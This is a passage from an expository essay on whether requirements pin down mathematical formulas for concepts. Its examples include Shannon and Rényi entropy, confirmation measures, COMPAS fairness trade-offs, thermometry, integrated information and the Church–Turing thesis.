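Mathematicians have since shortened the list of requirements. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by Tom Leinster, proves that continuity and a general form of grouping are enough to determine entropy up to a constant multiple. Some condition like continuity is still needed, because the usual axioms of set theory imply that some functions satisfy grouping but are not multiples of entropy.

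Shannon's theorem concerns entropy, but the engineers needed mutual information. In *The Inferential Foundations of Mutual Information*, Carrara and Vanslette (2019) note that Shannon gave no similar derivation for mutual information, and they supply one. Their main principle is that the amount of correlation should change only when a change to the probabilities requires it. For instance, altering one part of a system should not affect the correlations within another, independent part. They find that only mutual information meets their criteria, up to a choice of scale. *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (2021) derives the same formula from six conditions, one of which is that a variable carries no information about a constant. Part of the proof shows that the information a variable carries about itself must be a multiple of its entropy.

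Wentworth's argument is just that the number of bits the sender saves has only one value, at least for long messages. So specifying a task can determine a formula as firmly as a list of requirements can.

### A weaker requirement and a weak key

Shannon called his theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and thought that the real justification for entropy lay in its consequences. *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics* describes grouping as the strongest of his three requirements and not very intuitive. It also reports a further difficulty raised by Jos Uffink: apart from the theorem about coding messages, the most important consequences that Shannon drew also hold for a wide class of other measures.

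Many people would find it more natural to require only additivity, meaning that the uncertainties of two independent experiments add up. For example, the uncertainty of a coin toss and a die roll together should equal the uncertainty of the toss plus that of the roll. Grouping implies additivity, and Baez, Fritz and Leinster explain in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) that it is essentially a stronger form of it, which also covers a second choice that depends on the result of the first.

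The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied what happens with the weaker requirement. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), showed that it leaves a whole family of formulas,

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log₂ Σ p^α

with one for each positive α other than 1. It is easy to see why they are additive. For two independent experiments, each joint probability is a product, so the sum Σ p^α for the pair is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches Shannon's entropy. All the formulas give log₂ n for n equally likely outcomes, so they agree on fair coins and dice. They don't all satisfy grouping, though. With α = 2, Shannon's three-way choice has an uncertainty of 1.36 bits, but splitting it into two steps gives 1.42.

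The difference can be enormous. Suppose a faulty device generates secret keys that are 0 half the time and otherwise a random 128-bit string. By grouping, the Shannon entropy is 1 bit for which kind of key it is, plus half of 128 bits, or about 65 bits. A properly random 65-bit key has the same entropy, and an attacker would need about 18 billion billion guesses on average to find it. But an attacker who guesses 0 finds the faulty device's key on the first attempt half the time.

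Both numbers are right, because they answer different questions. The table shows four members of Rényi's family, three of them as limits.

| Order α | Entropy of the key | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 128 bits | How long must labels be if every possible key gets its own label of the same length? |
| Towards 1 (Shannon) | 65 bits | How many bits per key does it take to store a long list of keys? |
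| 2 | 2 bits | How likely are two separately generated keys to match? (1 in 4) |
| Towards infinity | 1 bit | How likely is the best single guess to be right? (1 in 2) |

One can store the keys in 65 bits each on average by writing the zero key as a single 0 and any other key as a 1 followed by the whole string. Half the entries then take 1 bit and half take 129. The 65-bit figure also measures how hard it is to guess a long list of keys all at once. An attacker needs only one guess for a 50% chance of getting a single key, but roughly 2^65,000 guesses for the same chance of getting a list of a thousand, because about half the keys on a typical list are random strings.

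Rényi traced the family to a choice of average. The zero key has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each of the others has 129 bits. Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average, 65 bits. For α = 2, one averages 2^(−surprisal), which gives about 1/4, and then converts back to bits, which gives 2. This exponential average gives more weight to likely outcomes, which the attacker tries first. For a closely related quantity, the information gained when one set of probabilities replaces another, Rényi proved that ordinary and exponential averages are the only ones compatible with his other requirements, including additivity.

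Other requirements can also narrow the choice to one formula without grouping. One is that the uncertainty about two things together never exceeds the sum of their separate uncertainties. Combined with additivity and two mild conditions about relabelling outcomes and ignoring impossible ones, this leaves only Shannon's entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, and weighted sums of the two. Continuity then rules out the logarithm and any sum that includes it, because the logarithm jumps when an outcome with almost no chance of happening is added. Even with these requirements, 65 bits would not be a sensible measure of how well the faulty device protects a secret.

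### No formula

Sometimes reasonable requirements rule out every formula. In 2011 David Reshef and colleagues proposed the maximal information coefficient, or MIC, for finding related variables in large data sets. *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2013) explains that a data set often contains far too many associations to examine, so researchers want to rank them by strength. For a fair ranking, they want a measure to be "equitable", meaning that it gives similar scores to equally noisy relationships whatever their shape, so that a noisy straight line doesn't outrank an equally noisy wave.

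To calculate MIC, one lays a grid over a scatter plot, works out the mutual information between columns and rows, and divides it by the logarithm of the number of columns or rows, whichever is smaller. MIC is the highest result from any grid whose number of boxes is within a set limit. Without the limit, a grid with two columns and a separate row for every point would give almost any data the maximum score of 1.

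Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, turned equitability into an exact requirement. Suppose y = f(x) + noise. The squared correlation between f(x) and y, R², measures how closely y follows the curve. An equitable measure should depend only on R², not on the curve. The noise may depend on x only through f(x). This allows for cases such as real instruments, which are often noisier at high readings.

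They proved that no measure meets this requirement unless it gives every pair of variables the same score. The proof uses two different curves to describe the same data. Let x take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and let y equal x. With f(x) = x there is no noise, and R² is 1. Choose a curve h that sends these four values to −1, 2, −2 and 1, and count the difference between y and h(x) as noise. The rules allow this noise because it depends only on h(x), but the correlation between h(x) and y is zero. The data haven't changed, so an equitable measure has to give the same score to R² = 1 and R² = 0. Other curves give the values in between.

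The proof depends on a broad definition of noise, under which the noise term contains the whole relationship. If we also require the noise to average zero at every value of x, f(x) must be the average of y at that x, so R² has a single value for each pair of variables and is itself an equitable measure. The impossibility therefore comes from the particular wording of the requirement. However, the formula that the new wording allows is not symmetric. For the leak that defeated the engineers, R² is 1 when one predicts the secret from the signal, but 0 when one predicts the signal from the secret.

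Kinney and Atwal make a different repair, requiring that x and f(x) get the same score with y whenever y depends on x only through f(x). Mutual information meets this requirement because processing a signal can never add information to it. They illustrate this with a game of telephone, in which the third child's words depend more on the second child's than on the first's. MIC does not meet the requirement, and it also stays at 1 in some cases where added noise has reduced the mutual information from infinity to one bit.

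The designers of MIC replied in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) that they had never claimed perfect equitability. They had meant that one measure could be more equitable than another even if neither was perfect. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015), also by the designers, confirmed that neither MIC nor mutual information is perfectly equitable. It also found that Kinney and Atwal's simulations, which favoured mutual information, covered only one kind of noise and one sample size, and that estimates of MIC performed better over a wider range. Despite their interest in this result, the designers are right that an unattainable requirement can still be useful for comparing measures, but it can't show that any of them captures the concept.

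### What a uniqueness theorem proves

When a uniqueness theorem shows that only one formula meets the requirements, anyone who objects to the formula has to say which requirement is wrong. That is usually easier to discuss than the formula itself, but this approach works only if all the requirements are stated explicitly.

Cox's theorem shows how hard this can be to check. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense. He assumed that people can express each degree of belief as a single number, and he added two requirements. The first is that how strongly someone believes a statement should determine how strongly they believe its negation. The second is that their belief in "A and B" should depend only on their belief in A and their belief in B supposing that A is true. In probability theory, a statement with probability x has a negation with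 probability 1 − x, and the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. People usually take the theorem to mean that any system meeting Cox's two requirements is probability on a different scale.

This version is false. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed in 1990 that taking the smaller of the two beliefs, instead of multiplying them, meets both requirements. Requiring the combined belief to rise smoothly whenever either part rises excludes their rule. But Halpern (1999), in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a system with finitely many possibilities that meets these stricter conditions and still isn't probability on any scale.

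The belief in "A and B and C" should be the same whether one combines A with B first or B with C first. Cox's proof needed the rule for combining beliefs to have this property for all numbers between 0 and 1. But a single roll of a die has only 64 events, so the requirement applies to only a limited set of numbers and leaves the rule unconstrained elsewhere. A correct proof can fill this gap by assuming that beliefs come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many possibilities.

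Paul Snow objected that Cox had stated the missing assumption in 1946. In May 1999, in a public message headed *counterexample to cox*, Snow thanked Halpern for acknowledging that he had not refuted a theorem of Cox's. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), Halpern agrees that he was wrong to accuse Cox of overlooking the problem, but he thinks the correction makes the theorem less convincing because the assumption is so strong. Together with smoothness, the assumption already forces the rule to be multiplication on some scale, even without the requirement about "A and B".

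Halpern discusses several ways to repair the theorem. One is to assume that a person could add any number of irrelevant coin tosses to the things they have beliefs about and still follow the same rules. This seems reasonable, since a coin on the table shouldn't change how anyone reasons about a die. But Halpern worries that the assumption constrains beliefs about events nobody wanted to consider. It also excludes anyone who recognises only a few grades of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". The theorem is still a strong argument for probability, but mainly for people who already accept that belief comes in continuous degrees.

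### The sphere and the circle

One reader of Wentworth's essay asked why a concept should pick out a single formula. Wentworth replied with an example from geometry. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, which together form a sphere. The equation is enough if we had a sphere in mind, but not if we had a circle in mind. We could add z = 4x − y, which picks out a circle on the sphere, but countless other equations would also do that, and we would have no reason to think this circle was the right one.

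On this view, the requirements should leave the same formulas that the concept allows, whether one or many. Wentworth likewise says that when a concept is vague, the vagueness in the mathematics should match the vagueness in the concept. He also accepts that expecting exactly one formula needs a separate argument.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it makes uniqueness less appealing, because the number of formulas that meet the requirements no longer shows whether the list of requirements is right or complete. If "uncertainty" means only something that adds up over independent experiments, all of Rényi's entropies are acceptable measures of it. Someone who insists on Shannon's has to defend using the ordinary average, which is easy for long messages and much harder for a single key.

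## What does it mean when plausible formulas disagree?

When the requirements leave several formulas standing, people have to work out whether the formulas really disagree and, if they do, why.

### Harmless differences

Celsius and Fahrenheit readings match only at −40 degrees, but the two scales aren't rival accounts of temperature, because a fixed rule converts one into the other. Often a looser agreement is enough, where two measures always agree on which of two cases scores higher. *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* calls such measures "ordinally equivalent". Variance and standard deviation are ordinally equivalent, since variance is the square of standard deviation, so either can be used to tell which of two machines is less variable.

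This equivalence covers only questions about order. Suppose one workshop has two machines with standard deviations of 1 and 7 millimetres, and another has two machines at 4.5 millimetres each. The first workshop has the lower average standard deviation (4 against 4.5) but the higher average variance (25 against 20.25). Averages depend on the size of the numbers as well as their order, so whether a difference between formulas is harmless depends on how people use the numbers.

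Formulas really disagree when they rank the cases people care about in different orders. This may happen for at least four reasons: people may not understand the concept well enough yet, they may have picked one formula without arguing for it, one word may cover several concerns, or the formulas may suit different tasks.

### Thermometers that agreed at two points

Early thermometer makers marked the thermometer liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between the marks into equal steps. All thermometers made this way agree at both marks, whatever liquid they contain. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, compares the readings of three liquids between the marks.

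| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

These five cases have the same order on the mercury and alcohol scales, but temperature steps that are equal on one scale can be unequal on the other. The steps from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 on the mercury scale are 44 and 56 degrees on the alcohol scale. This matters to anyone who wants to know, for example, whether warming water by each further degree takes the same amount of heat.

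Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law connecting the two, but testing that law seems to require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this "the problem of nomic measurement".

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem by mixing hot and cold water. If every degree takes the same amount of heat, equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 should give a mixture at 50, and other proportions should give other known temperatures. In a mixture that should have been at 40, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But John Dalton argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they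 were colder. Pierre-Simon Laplace later argued for air thermometers, but his derivation assumed that heat is a fluid called caloric, an idea physicists have since abandoned.

The French physicist Victor Regnault avoided these theories by setting a more modest test, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, all thermometers of that type should at least agree in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test in results from 1847. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Not every gas behaved like air, and a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower when the air thermometer read about 320 °C.

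Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but didn't prove it correct. Air could expand unevenly as it warms, but in the same way at every density. Chang adds that the test might not have produced a winner, since several types of thermometer could have passed while disagreeing with each other, or every type could have failed.

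William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that doesn't depend on any particular substance. An ideal heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. The ratio between the heat it takes in and the heat it passes on depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. Kelvin used this to define the ratio of the temperatures themselves:

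T_hot / T_cold = heat taken in / heat passed on

For boiling water and melting ice, the ratio is about 1.366. If we also want 100 degrees between them, melting ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but experimenters can check what the definition implies about how real gases behave. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

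A later theory picked out one temperature scale and could also explain why the older instruments strayed from it, which is the clearest sort of evidence that people had not yet understood the concept. For example, the level in a mercury thermometer depends on how much the glass expands as well as the mercury, so different kinds of glass give different readings. De Luc lacked this evidence. He could see that his thermometers disagreed but had no uncontested way to tell which was closest to the truth.

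### How strongly does evidence support a hypothesis?

Philosophers who treat degrees of belief as probabilities mostly agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, but they disagree about how to measure the amount of confirmation. Suppose one piece of evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.05, and another raises that of a different hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80.

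| Measure | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.2 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It equals the factor by which the odds of the hypothesis rise. In the first case the odds go from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 99/19. The likelihood ratio ranks the two cases in the same order as the plain ratio. But if the probability of the second hypothesis had reached 0.90 instead, its likelihood ratio would be 9, and the ranking would match the one given by the difference.

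The choice of measure can affect arguments that don't mention it. Fitelson showed in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999) that seven well-known arguments about confirmation depend on which measure one uses. One of them responds to a puzzle about irrelevant additions. If an experiment confirms quantum mechanics, it also raises the probability of the combined claim that quantum mechanics is true and the president of the Mormon church is infallible. A common reply is that this isn't too worrying, because the experiment confirms the combined claim less than it confirms quantum mechanics alone.

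To test the reply, suppose a theory with a probability of 0.2 predicts a result with certainty, and the result had a prior probability of 0.4. Observing the result raises the theory's probability to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If we add an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the combination rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The increase is 0.30 for the theory alone and 0.15 for the combination, so the reply works if we measure support by the difference. It also works for the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for the theory and 3 for the combination. But the ratio of the new probability to the old is 2.5 for both, so anyone who uses that measure can't give this reply.

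Fitelson found compelling reasons to prefer the difference to the ratio (strictly, the ratio's logarithm, which ranks cases the same way), but no compelling reasons to prefer it to the likelihood ratio. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) report that Fitelson's further work gives strong grounds for the likelihood ratio.

In *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013), the philosopher Peter Brössel checks nine measures against six requirements taken from the literature, and none meets them all. Two of the requirements contradict each other, so no measure could meet all six. One is that a hypothesis should get the maximum possible support from evidence that proves it. The other is that when the evidence makes two hypotheses about equally probable, the more informative one should get more support.

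Suppose somebody draws the king of hearts from a pack of cards. This proves that the card is a king and that it is red. Both hypotheses should get the same support under the first requirement, but "king" should get more under the second, because it rules out 48 of the 52 cards, while "red" rules out only 26. The likelihood ratio is infinite for both, while the difference is about 0.92 for "king" and 0.5 for "red".

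One can detect an unargued choice of measure, without knowing which measure is right, by rerunning the argument with each plausible measure. If the conclusion changes, the choice of measure is a premise that whoever makes the argument needs to defend.

### Two demands on a risk score

COMPAS is a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

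Both claims can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they almost have to conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. Take a group of N people in which a proportion p reoffend, known as the base rate. Suppose the score misses a proportion m of these reoffenders. It then correctly labels pN(1 − m) people as high risk. Let v be the precision, the proportion of people with the label who reoffend. For every correct label there are then (1 − v)/v wrong ones. The wrong labels all fall on the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend, so dividing by this number gives the false positive rate:

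false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates would have different false positive rates if both had a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
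| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 140 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second. Wrongly labelling 240 people in the second group instead of 60 would raise its false positive rate to 0.30, to match the first group's. But then only 140 of the 380 people labelled high-risk in the second group, or 37%, would reoffend, so the label would imply a quite different chance of reoffending in each group.

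Chouldechova's data cover 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, where the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual miss rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap.

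A better score would remove the conflict only if it produced no false positives. More accurate records might reduce the conflict, because the recorded base rates include only offences the authorities know about. If the police detect more of the offences in one group, the true base rates could be closer together than the recorded ones. Chouldechova also discusses the problems caused by biased data.

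The two sides are measuring fairness over different groups of people. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant labelled high-risk is to reoffend, which is the label's precision. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be labelled high-risk anyway, which is the false positive rate. Both are reasonable questions to ask about a score's fairness, and we can see this without a theory of fairness that combines them.

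Which matters more depends partly on what happens to people labelled high-risk. If the label adds a year to a sentence, people in the example who won't reoffend serve an average of about 110 extra days in one group and 27 in the other. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A wrong high-risk label may then do little harm to the person who gets it, and the people with the strongest complaint are those wrongly labelled low-risk. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The arithmetic supports this, because it shows which combinations of demands are impossible but leaves people to decide which demand to give up.

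### Two scales and a hundred bags

Like variance, mean absolute deviation measures spread, but it averages the sizes of the deviations instead of their squares. Suppose a grocer is choosing between two weighing scales. Scale A is always off by 1 gram, too high as often as too low. Scale B is exactly right nine times out of ten, and otherwise off by 5 grams in either direction.

| | Scale A | Scale B |
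|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation, one bag (grams) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance, one bag (grams squared) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation, total of 100 bags (grams) | about 8 | about 12 |

Someone who buys a single bag and loses money in proportion to the error should prefer scale B. A wholesaler who adds up the weights of 100 bags should prefer scale A, even if he also loses money in proportion to the error. For him, the variance for one bag ranks the scales correctly, while the mean absolute deviation for one bag ranks them the wrong way round.

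The reason is the central limit theorem. When one adds up many independent errors of the same kind, the total is approximately normal, and its spread depends only on the variance of a single error. The usual proof takes an error X with a mean of zero and looks at the average of e^(itX/√n), where i is the square root of −1 and t can be any number. These averages, taken together, determine the whole distribution. When n is large, the average is close to

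1 − t²σ²/(2n)

where σ² is the variance. There is no first-order term because the mean is zero, and the remaining terms shrink faster than 1/n. For the sum of n independent errors, one multiplies n of these factors together, which gives approximately e^(−t²σ²/2). This is the value for a normal distribution with variance σ², so no other feature of the original errors affects the limit. The theorem doesn't apply if the variance is infinite, and in that case the mean absolute deviation may still be usable.

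Once the buyer says what the scale is for, the dispute is settled. COMPAS is different because both demands apply to the same score at the same time, so describing how a court will use the score doesn't make them compatible.

### Integrated information

The disagreement over integrated information is harder to explain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness relates how conscious a system is to how much more information the whole generates than its parts do separately. To measure this, researchers typically work out how much the system's present state reveals about its past. They then divide the system where the links between its parts are weakest, and work out how much each part's present state reveals about that part's past. The information lost by dividing the system is the integrated information, usually written Φ.

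This leaves many details open. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), the physicist Max Tegmark sorts the possible measures by how they divide the system, which probabilities they compare and how they compare them. He lists 5 options for the first choice, 12 for the second and 7 for the third, which makes 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties leaves a handful, some of which turn out to be identical.

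Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures, two of which fall outside Tegmark's classification. Two others show how easily rival formulas can arise. One can describe the effect of dividing a system as a loss of information about the past or as a gain in uncertainty about it. On average these are equal if the system was equally likely to start in any state, as an early version of the theory assumed. In recordings of a real brain, some states are more common than others, and then the two amounts differ:

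uncertainty gained = information lost + mutual information between the parts at one moment

In a network of two nodes, each node's new value at each step is 0.4 times the sum of both old values, plus random noise. One formula measures integration as the information that dividing the network loses, and another measures it as the uncertainty that dividing the network adds. If the noise in the two nodes is independent, the first formula gives 0.12 bits and the second gives 0.30. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the first falls to −0.65 bits and the second rises to 1.24. The formulas agreed in the theory's original setting, and its early version gave no basis for choosing between them for brain recordings.

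Mediano and colleagues judged the measures by whether they reflect both integration, where the parts affect each other, and segregation, where the parts keep some independence. A good measure should therefore rise when the connections get stronger and fall when the parts share more noise. They tested the measures on networks with two or eight nodes and got the following results.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
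|---|---|---|
| Whole minus sum | Information lost by dividing the system | Erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by dividing the system | Mostly follows the shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information that the parts give only in combination | Reflects both integration and segregation |
| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost in working out the past if one ignores links between parts | Reflects both |
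| Geometric | Distance from the nearest system without those links | Mostly follows the strength of the connections |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of parts | Reflects both |

They then used all six measures to rank six networks of eight nodes. A one-way ring came first by four measures and second by the other two. The network that connects every node to every other one came last by all six. The order in between varied, with a two-way ring coming third by two measures, fourth by two and fifth by two. The results also depended on connection strength. Two of the networks came from an earlier search for high values of the whole-minus-sum measure. On that measure, they scored below the one-way ring at the strength used here, but highest when the connections were weaker.

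In random networks, the three measures that reflect both properties scored highest when the nodes were moderately correlated, as one would want. Mediano and colleagues recommend developing these three further. However, no two of the six measures agreed consistently across all the tests, and even the recommended ones have problems. For instance, integrated synergy depends on a definition of redundant information, and researchers have not agreed on one.

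The comparison was limited to linear networks with normally distributed noise, each divided into equal halves. Mediano and colleagues also warn against treating the six measures as approximations to Tononi's own versions of Φ, which consider what could have caused the present state and not just which states usually come before it. The theory has kept changing, and had reached version 4.0 by the time of *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023). In a 2019 paper cited by *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), Barrett and Mediano argued that Φ is not well defined for physical systems in general.

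### Could the concept be plural?

Someone could accept all these results but deny that they reveal any confusion. Perhaps "integration", like "fairness", covers several concepts, and each formula captures one of them. Carnap thought this had happened repeatedly in science. Two sides would argue fiercely over rival definitions, believing they were defining the same thing, and the controversy "evaporated into nothing" once they realised they had meant different things.

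A plural concept can also be more useful than a single standard one. Gupta describes a study that defined the American middle class by what people buy instead of by income. It found that some families with middle-class incomes struggle to pay for housing, child care and groceries. Black and Hispanic families made up a disproportionate share of this group, partly because they often have less inherited wealth. An agency that directed aid by income alone would overlook the families in this group. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova concludes that social scientists need clear concepts more than unified ones.

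But pluralism can make an inadequate formula too easy to defend. The engineers in Wentworth's fable could have defended correlation as a measure of "linear information", which it roughly is, and the enemy would still have read their messages. Brössel finds pluralism about confirmation attractive, but argues that its supporters must show that we need more than one measure. They also need a way to exclude measures that capture nothing important.

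The fairness and weighing examples meet this standard. People can ask each question without having seen the formula, and they lose something if they keep only one of the answers. Confirmation partly meets it. A laboratory that reports a DNA match can give every juror the same likelihood ratio of 4, whatever their prior beliefs. A juror who started at 0.50 should move to 0.80, while one who started at 0.01 should move only to about 0.04. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and the difference between a juror's new and old probabilities measures how far that juror's opinion should move. Both are worth knowing, but someone whose argument works with only one of them has to say which and why.

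Temperature is the best case against the pluralist. In Regnault's time, someone could have treated mercury temperature and air temperature as separate concepts. But mercury thermometers made of different glass also gave different readings, so to be consistent they would have needed a separate concept for each kind of glass. Nobody had a question about the heat of a furnace that only a thermometer made of Choisy-le-Roi crystal could answer. Kelvin's scale served the purposes of all these concepts better than they did.

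For integrated information, the answer depends on what researchers use it for. If they want to describe how networks behave, it is reasonable to accept several formulas. Mediano and colleagues point out that a negative value makes little sense as an amount of integration, but it makes sense if the formula measures whether the parts mostly complement or mostly duplicate each other. Accepting several formulas is harder to defend in a theory of how conscious a system is. If the theory says that consciousness corresponds to one quantity, measures that order systems differently can't all be that quantity. Mediano and colleagues also note that evidence connecting any of these measures to consciousness is scarce.

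Researchers could usefully check whether a measure is higher in people who are awake than in people under deep anaesthesia. But several measures might pass this test, just as all the early thermometers agreed about ice and boiling water. The measures would still disagree about the cases in between and about systems very unlike a human brain, which are the cases people most want a measure for.

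## What does it show when independent definitions agree?

Sometimes people start from different ideas of a concept, write very different definitions, and then prove that the definitions pick out exactly the same cases. This may suggest, but does not prove, that they have all captured the concept. The strongest example of such agreement comes from computability theory, which deals with what people can calculate by following rules.

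### Three definitions of computability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that gives the right result after finitely many steps, and that a person could follow with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. People can usually recognise such a method when they see it, so they don't need a definition to show that a problem has one. But they do need a definition to show that a problem has none, because they have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no effective method can decide whether any given formula of a basic logical system is provable.

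By then there were three definitions. Kurt Gödel's general recursive functions are those whose values one can work out from a suitable set of equations. For example, the equations f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = (n + 1) · f(n) define the factorial. Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked with lambda-definable functions, whose values come from repeatedly substituting one expression into another. Turing imagined a machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions.

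The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains every function that people can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a Turing machine's program is a list of instructions that a person could follow. Church saw the agreement between two such different and equally natural definitions as further reason to think they were general enough.

### Why Gödel changed his mind

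Gödel thought Church's proposal to define effective calculability as lambda-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He wasn't convinced by his own recursive functions either, because he doubted they covered every possible kind of recursion. According to Kleene, he seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's version appeared.

Turing began with a person calculating on squared paper. This person can tell apart only a limited number of symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance, and move only so far across the page at once. Their next step depends on the symbols in view and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing argued that a machine can reproduce this. It can put the squares of the page on a single tape, inspect them one by one, and replace a long jump with several short moves. It uses internal states in place of the person's states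 of mind.

Gödel attributed his change of mind to Turing's analysis of what a mechanical procedure is. The earlier definitions had no comparable argument connecting them to a person following rules. Turing's paper also added another equivalence proof, so agreement between the definitions may have helped persuade him too.

Gödel later doubted part of Turing's analysis, because the mind keeps developing and its states may not be limited in number. Turing had already offered a version that doesn't use states of mind. In it, the person writes a note after each step explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. They could stop at any point and continue another day from the note and the page alone. This seems a good answer to Gödel's doubt for calculation by rote, though it wouldn't settle anything about thought in general.

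### Systematic error

If several definitions of a concept are equivalent, either all of them capture it or none do. The logician Georg Kreisel therefore asked about the agreement between definitions of computability, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

The primitive recursive functions do not include every computable function, though for some time people thought they did. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) cite this class as a warning in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. Thoralf Skolem introduced these functions in 1923. They are built by repeating simpler operations. Addition repeats adding one, multiplication repeats addition, and powers repeat multiplication. Applied to 3 and 3, these three operations give 6, 9 and 27, and the next operation, which repeats powers, gives 7,625,597,484,987. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a computable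 function outside the class. It takes the level of the operation as one of its inputs, so it eventually outgrows any function built from a fixed number of levels.

A second definition would not have revealed the error. Suppose someone had defined the computable functions as those one can program using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. This looks quite different from Skolem's definition but gives exactly the same functions. Both leave out Ackermann's function because both allow an operation to be repeated only a number of times fixed in advance.

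The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. Suppose definitions that capture a concept have a 90% chance of agreeing. If definitions that miss it would agree only 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 9. But if a shared assumption gives them an 80% chance of agreeing even when they are wrong, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. In 1936, Emil Post independently published a definition based on a worker marking a row of boxes. His agreement with Turing is less surprising than Church's, so it is weaker evidence, because Post and Turing had nearly the same idea.

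The definitions from the 1930s also withstand an argument that shows primitive recursion leaves out some calculable functions. All the programs for primitive recursive functions can be listed, so we can define a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth program's result for n. Anyone could calculate this function, but it differs from every function on the list, so it isn't primitive recursive. The same argument fails for Turing machines because some of their programs never finish. The new function has no value at n if the nth program runs for ever on n, so it can be on the list without contradiction.

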